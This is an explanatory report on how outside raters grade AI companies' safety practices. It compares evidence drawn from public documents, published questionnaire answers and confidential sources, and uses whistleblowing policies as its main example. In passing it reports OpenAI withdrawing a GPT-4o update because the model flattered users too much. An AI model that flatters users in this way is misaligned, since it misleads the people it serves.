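# Public information and company-supplied evidence in AI developer safety ratings

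## What evidence a safety rating can use

A safety rating of an AI company is a grade or score that an outside organisation, the rater, gives the company for how it handles the risks of its models. The rater scores every company on the same questions, called indicators, such as whether the company tests a new model for dangerous abilities before release, or who inside the company has the power to stop a launch. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covered nine companies and 37 indicators. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all got an F.

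Safety ratings have different kinds of readers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) expects regulators to look for gaps in the law, investors to estimate their exposure, campaigners to find material, and firms that build products on another company's model to learn what liabilities they might inherit. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) adds journalists and consumers. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends the Future of Life Institute's index to corporate buyers as a benchmark of how a vendor governs itself, and notes that the index's grades average expert opinions and do not come from an audit.

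None of these readers can tell from a grade alone what evidence it rests on. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported a B for Anthropic and a C- for Google DeepMind in governance and accountability. The evidence behind those grades includes a policy that Anthropic published on its website and answers that Google wrote at FLI's request. A reader has different grounds for believing the policy than for believing the answers.

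### Four raters

FLI is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collect the evidence for the index, and seven outside experts use it to assign letter grades. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), described that evidence as largely public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures, supplemented by a survey; five of the nine companies responded.

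Researchers at Stanford and several other American universities have run the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model of the kind that underlies ChatGPT, and the index uses 100 indicators to measure how much its developer discloses. It does not measure safety directly. For example, a company earns a point for disclosing the carbon emissions of training, however large they are. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers 13 companies.

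SaferAI, a research nonprofit, scores safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies for identifying and limiting severe risks from their models. Stelling and colleagues, writing for SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria and found a median score of 18%.

AI Lab Watch is the website of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who described it in his launch post, *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, as unfunded and unaffiliated. It lists actions companies could take to improve safety and gives public information on what they are doing (Stein-Perlman, 2025). In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he said he was somewhat uneasy about the percentages and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. FLI dates the site's last update to September 2025, so it no longer describes current practice.

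The four ratings partly depend on one another. FLI takes its indicators for safety frameworks and some of the underlying evidence from SaferAI, but its own panel does the scoring. It also builds on AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research. An omission in SaferAI's evidence or AI Lab Watch's list could therefore carry over into FLI's index unless someone at FLI caught it.

### Who produced it, and who may read it

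When judging a safety rating, it is easy to confuse who produced a piece of evidence with who may read it. "Public" describes only who may read it. For example, results on a safety benchmark that Stanford runs and a company's system card, the technical document it issues with a new model, are both public, but Stanford produced the results and the company wrote the card.

Most of what raters read is material that companies produce about themselves, such as system cards. FLI's list of sources begins with system cards, research papers, policy documents, blog posts and interviews with company leaders, followed by outside benchmarks and press coverage. A company's statement about its own practice is a self-report, whether it appears on the company's website or in a questionnaire. FLI concedes that it cannot independently verify such claims and has to take official reports as truthful, which it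 calls a significant limitation.

Publishing a self-report does not verify it. xAI committed in its safety framework to share its evaluation results but, as Stelling and colleagues point out, then released Grok 4 without a model card. A rater who read only the framework would have credited xAI with a practice it had not followed. Verification means checking a self-report against something the company does not control. Publication makes this easier because employees, rivals and reporters can read the claim and contradict it. In xAI's case, the check was simple because anyone could see that the model card was missing.

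Taken together, the two questions yield three channels through which evidence reaches a rater. Material already public may come from the company or from anybody else, and everyone may read it. The other two channels carry company-supplied evidence, meaning information that a company hands over because the rater asked. If the rater makes it public along with the rating, it is a published answer. If the rater may use it but not publish it, it is confidential evidence. (An employee might also talk to a rater privately. That would be confidential too, but the company would not have supplied it.)

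The transparency index is a good example of a rating that publishes the answers it scores. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) includes reports on all 13 companies, seven submitted by the companies themselves and six prepared by the FMTI team. The first question in the *OpenAI Transparency Report* is how OpenAI acquires the data on which it builds its model. The report shows OpenAI's answer, the system card passage that the answer repeats, and the score, which is 0. The answer contains only general phrases about public, partner and user data that were already in the system card. Readers who think the score is too harsh can use this published material to dispute it.

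| Rater | Material already public | Published answers | Confidential evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | Yes, most of the evidence | Yes, a survey that FLI prints in full | No |
| FMTI | Yes, compiled by the FMTI team where a company sends no report | Yes, reports written by the companies | No |
| SaferAI | Safety frameworks only | No | No |
| AI Lab Watch | Yes | No | No |

SaferAI's rating is public-only, meaning it gives credit only for information that anyone can already read. AI Lab Watch, which Stein-Perlman compiles from public information, is also public-only. None of the four raters' stated methods includes a way to use confidential evidence.

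### One policy through three channels

A whistleblowing policy sets out how employees can report wrongdoing and what protects them if they do. Raters care about it because staff may be the first to notice that a model behaves alarmingly or that managers have skipped a test. The FMTI has an indicator for whistleblower protection, and FLI has three, which cover how much of the policy is public, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up.

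FLI scores the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy on 29 items, each from 0 to 10. It derived most of the items from international references, including ISO 37002 and the European Union's whistleblowing directive. It added several on AI, such as protection for an employee who reports that the company has broken its own safety framework. FLI gives an item 0 if it finds no information on it.

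Anthropic and OpenAI publish their policies, so a rater can score the text directly. OpenAI got 10 for promising to acknowledge a report within seven days and 10 for promising the employee feedback within three months. Anthropic got 0 on both, but it got 10 for a system that lets an anonymous reporter and the investigators write to each other, where OpenAI got 0. Anthropic averaged 5.7 and OpenAI 5.4. A rater can conclude from a published policy that the company has made these commitments to its staff in writing, and anyone who doubts a score can check it against the policy. The text does not show whether OpenAI's investigators actually reply within a week.

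Public material can also be very thin. Mistral states on its website that it has a formalised whistleblower policy, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI) found no such document; the average score was 0.5. Meta's code of conduct refers to a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that outsiders cannot retrieve. A rater can learn from such statements that a company claims to have a policy, but hardly anything about its contents. The 2025 appeal *Call on AI companies* objected that unpublished policies make neutral assessment impossible. At that time, OpenAI was the only major company to have released its policy in full. FLI's July 2025 edition had still classed Anthropic's as "fragments public".

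Google has no public whistleblowing policy, only a general code of conduct that names some reporting channels and prohibits retaliation. But it described its arrangements in detail in its published answers to FLI's survey, and FLI used those answers to give it an average score of 5.6, slightly above OpenAI, which has a published policy. On the AI items, Google scored 9 and OpenAI scored 6. Google also got full marks for protecting employees who go to the media after internal and official channels have failed, while OpenAI got 5 and Anthropic got 0. Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, FLI's president, had already cited Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as an example of progress.

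The rater has only a description of Google's policy, so it can safely conclude only that Google says the policy contains these protections. That is still useful evidence, because Google said it in public and an employee who knows the internal rules could expose a false answer. But nobody at FLI could check whether the policy attaches conditions to the right to approach the media, and such conditions matter a good deal in a document of this kind. Marking Google's summary and OpenAI's full text on the same scale from 0 to 10 makes the two scores look more alike than they are.

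Suppose Google let a rater read the internal policy on the condition that the rater not publish it. The rater could compare the survey answers with the policy and report whether they matched. It could also ask for figures, such as how many reports employees had filed and how many ended in a complaint of retaliation. FLI gave all nine companies 0 for keeping such metrics, but 0 also stands for missing information, so the score doesn't show whether a company keeps no statistics or just doesn't share them. A rater with confidential access could find out. The figures would still come from Google, though, and readers would have to trust them and the rater's judgment without seeing the evidence.

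None of these documents, public or secret, shows what happens to an employee who speaks up. For that, FLI uses court rulings and press reports, which are public and not written by the companies. Meta scored 4.7 for policy quality. But after Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, published a memoir, Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting it or disparaging the company, with fines of $50,000 for each breach. In its recommendations to Meta, FLI called the company's policy scores reasonable but undermined by this enforcement. Outside evidence also needs to be weighed. For example, a sales employee at Google UK told a tribunal that the company had retaliated against her for whistleblowing, but a judge later dismissed all her claims.

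### Missed practices and unearned credit

Under a public-only rule, FLI could have scored Google only on its code of conduct. Alibaba Cloud's score gives a rough idea of how much lower Google's might have been. FLI gave Alibaba 0.5, based on a public code of ethics that tells employees where to report and prohibits retaliation, and gave Google 5.6. The two companies' codes differ, so the comparison is inexact. Still, FLI lists only the survey as evidence for Google's score, and if Google's answers are accurate, a rater who refused to read them would have missed real protections for employees.

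Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that, under SaferAI's ratings, a company with strong internal practices may score below one with weaker practices and clearer documents. They respond that they chose criteria for things companies ought to document publicly, so a gap in the document is itself a shortcoming. This seems right for the level of risk at which a company promises to stop, for example, since outsiders cannot hold it to a limit they have never seen. It is less convincing for measures that a company has reason to keep secret. FLI gives spending on the security of model weights (the files that make up a trained model) as an example of a critical practice that it cannot assess, because companies rarely disclose it.

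Relying on company-supplied evidence can lead raters to give a company too much credit. Meta told FLI in the survey that it was still developing its protocols for reporting AI-related risks. FLI nonetheless gave Meta 10 out of 10 for explicitly protecting employees who report breaches of a safety framework, and cited a harassment policy and the survey as evidence. A harassment policy is unlikely to contain such a protection. If FLI based the score on the unfinished protocols, it gave Meta full credit for a protection that did not yet exist.

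Public documents can lead to the same mistake, as Grok 4 showed. But a company probably risks more by putting a commitment in its published framework than in a questionnaire, because California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation, and they doubt that outsiders can reliably detect one. Without independent auditing, they argue, outsiders can't distinguish a careful company that documents little from a careless one that documents a great deal.

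## Scoring from published documents alone

A public-only rating is in practice a review of documents. The rater sets a cutoff date, decides which documents to accept, searches them for a passage on each indicator and scores that passage. A second person usually scores or checks the same passage. Some raters then offer the company a right of reply, a chance to correct the draft before publication. Any of these choices can change a company's score even if its behaviour stays the same.

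SaferAI's assessment of twelve safety frameworks shows in detail how the scoring works. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is a better example of the search for documents. In it, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on eight promises the companies had made to the American government in 2023 and 2024, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the text the companies had signed, which made 480 company-indicator pairs.

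### Which documents, and up to when

Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published by 31 December 2024. Apple, which scored lowest at 13%, had signed in July 2024 and so had about five months to document its work, while the other fifteen companies had at least fifteen months.

The date matters even more for safety frameworks, because companies keep revising them. When a company changed its framework during SaferAI's assessment, Stelling and colleagues rescored the affected criteria. But Anthropic released version 3 of its policy in February 2026, after they had finished, so its top score of 34% applies to version 2.2, from May 2025. xAI included specific capability thresholds in its draft framework but removed them from the final version in August 2025, so a rater who stopped reading in July would have given xAI credit for them.

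Wang and colleagues accepted only what a company had deliberately disclosed about itself. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly so that each company would control its own score. Under these rules, Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnership with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, although the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave credit for a step towards a commitment even if the company was also doing something that worked against it.

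SaferAI is stricter still and now reads only a company's framework. Its first ratings, in 2024, drew on everything the company had published, including system cards and research papers. Stelling and colleagues argue that a framework is a standing commitment, while a paper may describe something the company did once. Their example is open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed in advance. Anthropic described doing this in 2022, but if its current framework doesn't mention it, a rater can't tell whether Anthropic still does it. They also worry that a broader rule would favor large companies, which publish more, and that system cards vary in depth even within one company.

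The narrower rule can also exclude public evidence. SaferAI gave Anthropic 90% and OpenAI 25% for encouraging staff to speak up, because OpenAI's framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not itself promise not to retaliate. FLI read the policy, which OpenAI had published elsewhere, and gave it nearly the same score as Anthropic's.

### Finding the passages

Wang and colleagues first collected each company's main documents by hand, including blog posts, transparency reports, model cards and bug bounty pages. Then, for each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, a script asked Perplexity, an AI search service, what the company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit the indicator. The researchers opened every link it returned, judged whether the document was relevant, and scored the companies using both the hand-collected documents and the relevant search results.

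The researchers do not claim to have found everything, since companies take documents offline or put them several layers deep in a website. The wording of the question probably also biased the search slightly, because it covered actions that fit a commitment but not actions that conflict with one.

SaferAI hardly needs to search for documents because it reviews only twelve frameworks, reportedly totaling a little over 100 pages. It can still miss a sentence in one of them.

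### From passage to score

SaferAI scores each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company gets 0 if it doesn't mention what the criterion covers, 50 if it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 only if it meets the highest standard. A commitment worded as "we may consider" earns less than one worded as "we will". For each of the 780 company-criterion pairs, Stelling and colleagues publish the score, the supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

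One criterion, for example, is whether the company has an executive risk officer, a senior manager whose job is to oversee risk. Anthropic got 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions on training and deployment. The scorers had reservations because Anthropic's framework does not make clear whether the officer's role is to make these decisions or to challenge them. Cohere, where the chief executive delegates authority over risk to the chief scientist, got 25%, and nine companies got 0%.

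Wang and colleagues scored each indicator 1 or 0. A 0 can mean that the company's documents were too thin or that the search found none. A yes-or-no scale also needs a rule for indicators that don't apply to a company. Theirs was generous on watermarking, where companies that make no audio or image models got the points anyway, which helped fourteen of the sixteen companies get a perfect score on that commitment. The scoring was harsh on the protection of model weights, where eleven companies got 0, although the researchers doubt that this commitment suits firms that mostly don't develop models.

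Two of the researchers independently scored every pair, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or 75.6%. Two people who each awarded points to a random half of the pairs would agree on about half, so the scoring left considerable room for judgment. The researchers attribute the disagreements to uneven documentation and vague wording, such as what counts as "advancing privacy". The whole team settled the disagreements by discussion. The FMTI's scorers agreed more often, on 89.4% of 1,300 pairs, but seven of the thirteen reports they scored came from companies that had answered the indicators directly.

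At SaferAI, one researcher scored three of the four parts of the assessment and another scored the fourth. Two colleagues then reviewed all the scores for consistency. This is a weaker check than independent double scoring, because a reviewer who sees the first score is likely to stay near it. It also produces no agreement rate, so readers can't tell how often an independent scorer would have disagreed.

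The process that Stelling and colleagues describe ends with this internal review. The FMTI goes further and sends every company its draft scores, including companies that submitted no report, and allows a week for a first response. A right of reply complicates a public-only rating, though. If a company points to a public page the rater overlooked, it is only correcting the search. But if it replies with unpublished information, the rater must either ignore it or ask the company to publish it first to keep the rating public-only.

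### SaferAI's results

Anthropic scored 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, the Emirati company G42 at 24%, Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and Nvidia each 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. SaferAI took its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices, and it expected low scores.

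Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best practice found at any company on each criterion, which they call the peer ceiling. This ceiling is 51%, almost three times the median score of 18%. The gap is widest in risk governance, which covers matters such as audits and board oversight. The median there is 20% and the ceiling is 75%, so a company could improve a lot by copying its competitors. In risk analysis and evaluation, the ceiling is only 28%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they are willing to accept, so none of them has a good model for the others to copy.

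The ranking depends heavily on the choice of documents. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring released models, while Google DeepMind uses more discretionary language. AI Lab Watch also considered work outside the companies' frameworks, such as safety research.

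G42's third place calls for some caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework. The paper discloses this, and readers can check the quotations behind G42's scores. They can also catch mistakes, such as the paper giving G42 25% for internal audit in one passage and 10% in another.

### AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman rebuilt AI Lab Watch from scratch in May 2025. Readers could click on a company, a category or a single cell to see the information behind a score. A copy of the site from July 2025 covers seven companies. For sharing information about incidents and risks, Stein-Perlman gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 32%, xAI 28%, Google DeepMind 13%, and Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek 0%. For planning ahead for dangerous capabilities, Google DeepMind scored highest, at 26%, and OpenAI got 0%.

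Stein-Perlman weighted each criterion by its importance for safety and by how much one could learn from it. This is sensible for a rating based only on public information, since a topic on which published documents are a poor guide can count for less. But a very important topic may then have little effect on the total.

Readers questioned the percentages. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, asked why the site displayed so many numbers if its author didn't feel great about them. Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing, and that more cautious alternatives would leave out a lot of real information. Another reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant. SaferAI's written descriptions of each level partly explain what its own scores mean.

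When Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, he wrote that he might return or hand it over to someone else. Ratings based only on public information don't require the companies' help, but they do require someone to keep reading what the companies publish.

### How much a search misses

In 2025, the FMTI team looked for public information on the six companies that had sent no report. Team members searched company websites, code repositories, model cards, research papers and filings with regulators. They also gave the task to an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude 4, which could make up to ten web searches per indicator, restricted to the company's own sites. The team then compared the two sets of findings for each indicator and noted where either the team or the agent had found more.

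| Company | Indicators on which the agent missed information the team had found | Indicators on which the agent found more than the team |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 16 | 16 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 13 |
| DeepSeek | 9 | 11 |
| Midjourney | 4 | 8 |
| Mistral | 6 | 17 |
| xAI | 4 | 13 |
| Average | 8 | 13 |

Specialists who spent weeks searching found less information than the agent on an average of 13 indicators out of 100. The true number of gaps is probably higher, because the comparison misses information that neither found. An extra passage doesn't always earn a point, so a gap doesn't necessarily mean the score was wrong.

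The agent and the team tended to miss different things. On training data and computing power, the agent missed information on 2.8 indicators per company and added something on only 0.5. On how people use a model and what rules apply to them, it missed information on 2.7 and added something on 8.7. Wan and colleagues think this is because facts about training are usually deep inside a few documents that someone has to read closely. The agent was better at finding small pieces of information scattered over many pages. The team combined both sets of findings in its reports and did all the scoring itself.

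The agent also returned more false positives than the team, which mostly avoided passages that looked relevant to an indicator but were not. The agent's answers were much longer, which left more room for these errors, and spotting them often took deep expertise. A rater who let such an agent work unchecked would risk crediting companies with disclosures they had never made.

Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published everything in English, so a Chinese-speaking member of the team handled the affected indicators. If only one person can read a source, the second scorer has to rely on that person's reading. Language may partly explain why the two searches differed most on Alibaba, but it can't be the only reason, because the figures for DeepSeek are close to the average.

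### Coverage without the companies' consent

Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), which did not score them. SaferAI scored all three because it needed only what they had already published, so a company cannot block this kind of rating by refusing to cooperate.

A company can still stay out of SaferAI's ranking by publishing no framework. Mistral, Zhipu AI and four other companies promised frameworks at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul and never published them. SaferAI names these six companies but doesn't score them, whereas Cohere, which published the framework it had promised, was scored and ranked last.

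Outsiders can also repeat the work, because Wang and colleagues released their scores, justifications, search scripts and sources. A commercial search service may return different links the next time, however. Campaigners can use such material too. Wang and colleagues cite Kogen's 2024 study of Ranking Digital Rights, which has scored technology and telecommunications companies since 2015 on how they respect users' rights. Kogen reviewed internal documents and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. She concluded that the 2018 edition had given social movements clear, newsworthy information that they could adapt to their own purposes.

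Asking the companies does not always change the findings much. In 2024 *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories of the White House commitments what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues say their findings largely agree with the magazine's. However, the replies were brief, so this agreement is weak evidence of what a detailed questionnaire would have revealed.

### Security and other unpublished practice

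Public-only scoring is weakest on security. In a 2024 comment on *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Dan H objected that, as he understood it, Google had better information security than OpenAI and Anthropic because it had far more experience protecting assets. Stein-Perlman shared that impression and replied that objective criteria based on public information capture security quality poorly. He said he had included disclaimers about this in several places and would welcome better criteria. Dan H mentioned that Google used physical security keys, which others did not do reliably, but he was unsure what a good checklist would look like.

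The scores of Wang and colleagues show the same pattern. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and the published averages imply that Google met only one. If Dan H and Stein-Perlman were right about Google, the score measured how much each company had written about its security and ranked the companies in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness could weaken security, but they point out that each indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably say more without harm.

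Dan H also thought that AI Lab Watch should give OpenAI credit for promising 20% of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling more capable future systems. Stein-Perlman replied that the promise covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, and that this might be quite little. Dan H had heard OpenAI employees complain that the team had too much computing power. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that Dan H might have private information, but he judged the promise by the minimum that its public wording required. This approach keeps rumours and flattering anecdotes out of a rating, but it also misses anything a company does beyond its written promise.

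Outsiders know even less about models that a company uses only internally, since they can't test them. California now requires large developers to publish frameworks that also cover internal deployment, which at least gives raters a text to score. Stelling and colleagues can check whether a framework describes a process, but they write that they would need internal documents and data on whether the safeguards work to judge how good the process is.

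## Questionnaires whose answers are published

A rater can ask a company about practices the company has not written up, as FLI does with its survey. Because FLI publishes the answers, a company will only share what it is willing to make public.

### How the survey works

FLI emailed its latest survey to the companies on 20 April 2026 and passed the evidence to its seven reviewers on 3 June, so the companies had at most a little over six weeks to respond. The largest part of the survey, with 16 questions, is about whistleblowing. The rest covers testing by outsiders before a model's release, the use of new models inside the company, and the company's safety practices and teams.

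The survey's instructions give a total of 34 questions, but FLI's description of its methods gives 35. The extra question seems to be in the section on outside testing, which has seven questions although its heading gives the number as six. FLI expanded its questions about the testers' independence for this edition and may have forgotten to update the count.

Most questions are multiple choice with room for a comment. Each company gets a personal link that its staff can share, so several departments can work on the answers. Companies may skip any question that is difficult or inconvenient. FLI tells them not to include confidential information, because it plans to publish all responses in full once the grading is over. A company with different whistleblowing policies in different regions answers for the policy that covers most of its frontier AI staff. The answers may therefore overstate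 the protections of employees elsewhere, unless the company mentions the difference in a comment.

FLI does not ask how companies protect their model weights, so its survey does not fill the biggest gap in ratings based only on public information. A published questionnaire is probably the wrong way to find this out, since a company with good reasons to keep its security measures secret would have to skip the question. OpenAI used the text box at the end of the survey to describe its security work, including a bug bounty and a grant programme, but gave no details on how it protects its weights.

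### Who has answered

| Edition | Companies graded | Companies that answered the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 7 | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) |
| Winter 2025 | 8 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai |
| Summer 2026 | 9 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai |

It is less clear which companies answered the survey for the first edition, in 2024. FLI wrote in 2026 that xAI had failed to submit a response "for the first time since the first edition". This could mean that xAI had answered every earlier survey, or that it had last failed to answer in 2024.

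The announcement of the winter edition is also easy to misread. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, wrote that five leading companies had taken part in the survey for the first time. He must have meant that the number of participants had reached five for the first time, because OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI had already answered in the summer. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were new.

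Five companies again answered the survey in summer 2026, with Meta joining and xAI dropping out. Only OpenAI and Z.ai have answered all of the last three surveys. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have answered none of them, nor has Mistral, which FLI first graded in 2026. As a result, the survey mostly adds detail on companies that already publish a lot. Z.ai is the exception, since it has no published safety framework and outsiders had less information about it.

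The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has not yet published a Winter 2026 edition of its index. In early October 2026, its homepage still listed the summer edition as current. FLI publishes the index twice a year and released the winter 2025 edition in December, so the next one is probably about two months away.

### From answer to grade

FLI's staff compile grading sheets that list all the evidence on each company under each indicator, and they highlight whatever comes from the survey. For example, the entry on whether OpenAI would notify governments of dangerous findings quotes OpenAI's answer and adds "Company Survey Q.29". Readers can therefore tell which facts came from the survey and look up the original answers.

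It is much harder to tell how an answer affected a grade. The reviewers get the grading sheets and the survey answers, and each grades only their assigned domains, such as governance or risk assessment. FLI gives them a short description of what each letter grade means but no fixed weights for the indicators. One reviewer might give a lot of weight to a company's answers on whistleblowing, while another bases the governance grade mostly on its legal structure. FLI averages the reviewers' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

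The reviewers' comments suggest that they gave little weight to a company's statement that it had a plan. FLI asked the companies whether they had a plan for the safety and control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people. OpenAI and Meta said they had a public plan. Anthropic and Z.ai said they had an internal one, which Z.ai had not published because the field was moving fast and much was still uncertain. Google DeepMind gave no answer. The reviewers nonetheless found "no explicit safety strategy" at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

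An unflattering answer can have a more visible effect. OpenAI told FLI that outside testers finished their safety tests after many OpenAI teams had started using the model. FLI reported this as a weakness, and one of its four recommendations to OpenAI is to evaluate the risks of internal use beforehand. FLI also wrote that OpenAI was the only company to disclose the order of these steps, which seems wrong because another company's published answer is "Before".

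FLI made other mistakes in handling the answers. Google DeepMind told FLI that it had fully implemented its safety framework, but the grading sheet lists the implementation as still in progress. FLI also asked whether companies had released the same version of a model that they had tested. It printed Google's answer about Gemini 3.1 Pro in both Google's and OpenAI's columns, so OpenAI's answer is missing. Readers can find such errors because FLI publishes both the sheets and the answers. The companies would probably find them faster, but FLI doesn't mention having them check the sheets before the reviewers assign grades.

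Some of the answers behind the 2026 scores are not in the 2026 report. On whistleblowing, Google DeepMind chose the option "No changes since last year" and skipped the rest of the section. The detailed answers that earned it a 5.6 for policy quality must therefore come from an earlier survey, where readers have to look to check the score. Z.ai chose the same option and scored 0, presumably because it had never given FLI any details.

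### What the answers added

In the survey, Meta confirmed that the whistleblower policy named in its code of conduct exists but is not public. It said that all its personnel can read the policy and that the code of conduct summarises it. FLI asks companies that keep their policy private to explain why, but Meta gave no reason. Readers learn little more from the survey about what the policy contains.

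Meta also described the procedure it is developing for reports about AI risks. Employees will be able to report anonymously, and all reports will go to the chief AI officer, the director of alignment and risk, and an internal governance body. The chief AI officer leads Meta's superintelligence lab, and an employee who wanted to report him might well hesitate if he would receive the report. Nobody outside Meta could have raised this concern without the company's answer. FLI gave Meta 0 on whether it has a separate channel for complaints about senior executives.

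In response to FLI's questionnaire, OpenAI said it has no written policy of informing an outside authority when tests show that a model exceeds the level of risk at which its own framework forbids release. Companies rarely publish which policies they lack, so a rater using only public information could have said only that it found no such policy. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the law defines these as events such as a loss of control that injures someone, so a worrying test result would not necessarily qualify.

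The answers about outside testers are perhaps the most informative. OpenAI said it had no financial ties to the American and British government institutes that test AI models, or to METR, a nonprofit that does the same. It said it had no governance ties to Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio, but did not say the same about financial ties. OpenAI therefore probably has some financial relationship with these three. It added that it gives testers free credits to use its models, which it does not regard as a financial incentive. Google DeepMind said that it pays its testers and that the payment never depends on their conclusions. Anthropic and Meta left the question blank.

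FLI then named OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies whose payments limit the testers' independence. It noted only that the others disclosed little. That criticism is fair, but a company reading it could conclude that skipping the question is safer than answering it.

Many other answers added hardly anything. FLI asked companies which emergency measures they had in place, and Anthropic gave links to its safety framework and other documents, which FLI's staff could have found themselves. FLI also asked how many technical staff work mainly on safety research. OpenAI listed eight teams and projects without any numbers, and Anthropic and Meta named some of their teams. Only Z.ai gave a figure, "10+".

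### Ready-made options

Multiple-choice questions make it easy to compare companies. For example, FLI asked for the highest level of access that outside testers had to a model before release, and gave five options ranging from the ordinary product with all its filters to direct access to the model's internal workings. Google DeepMind chose the second option, access with the safety filters switched off. OpenAI chose the third, access to a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. A reader can see at once that OpenAI's testers got closer to the model's full abilities, which would take much longer to work out from two system cards that describe the testing in different terms.

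The answer options often run from worst to best, so a company that wants a better grade can see which answer will look good. For example, the options on notifying authorities run from having no policy, to telling a regulator, to telling a regulator and the public.

FLI's question on emergencies listed five measures, including a live drill in the past twelve months and an emergency plan with a round-the-clock duty roster. Z.ai ticked all five and cited no documents. In its summary, FLI credits Z.ai with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure", probably based at least partly on the ticked boxes. OpenAI chose "Other" and described its procedures in several paragraphs, giving the example of a GPT-4o update it had withdrawn because the model flattered users too much. OpenAI's answer is harder to compare with other companies' answers, but outsiders can check the example.

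Companies do not always choose the best-looking option, though. OpenAI said that it had not tried training GPT-5.5 to excel at dangerous tasks, which is a way to find out how much harm a model could do in the wrong hands. It said another test was more suitable for a model whose weights it doesn't release. It also endorsed only one of FLI's three principles for keeping a model's reasoning readable to humans. Z.ai said that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. These answers suggest that the companies are willing to report bad news, but they don't show that the flattering answers, which FLI cannot verify, are accurate.

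The ticked boxes can also mislead when a company's comments contradict them. FLI asked Google DeepMind whether it had released the same version of Gemini 3.1 Pro that it had tested. Google DeepMind chose the option that it had changed the model further and described all the changes in its documentation, but wrote in its comment that there had been very minor changes and that the model card did not mention them. FLI offered another option for undocumented changes, which fits the comment better. In its defence, Google said it had described such changes for Gemini 3.0 Pro, which it considers its last new flagship model.

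OpenAI's answer on publication has the same problem. It ticked five of the seven options on what testers may do with their findings, including that they may publish without OpenAI's approval once the model is out. Its comment limits this to tests run on the released model, and testers need permission to publish results from before the release. A rater who counted only the ticked boxes would give OpenAI too much credit.

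Companies may interpret the answers differently even when they choose from the same list. FLI asked companies how far they had implemented their safety frameworks. Google DeepMind answered "fully", Anthropic and Meta answered "substantially", and OpenAI said implementation was still in progress. FLI asked companies that answered "substantially" to say what was missing, but neither Anthropic nor Meta did. A framework that promises less is also easier to implement fully, so the answers are weak evidence of which company is safest.

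FLI's survey also did not clearly specify which models the answers are about. The section on outside testing lists GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the relevant models, a list apparently left over from an earlier edition. OpenAI answered for GPT-5.5 and Google DeepMind for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Anthropic linked to its documentation for Claude Opus 4.7. Covering the newer models is sensible, but readers have to work out from the comments which models the companies meant.

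### When governments ask

The British government tried a similar exercise before the AI safety summit it hosted in 2023. It asked companies for their safety policies, which the companies published and researchers at Cambridge scored. A company that replies with a policy document can't just tick the best answer, but it can choose what to emphasise. The scorers then face the same difficulty with gaps in the text as SaferAI does with safety frameworks.

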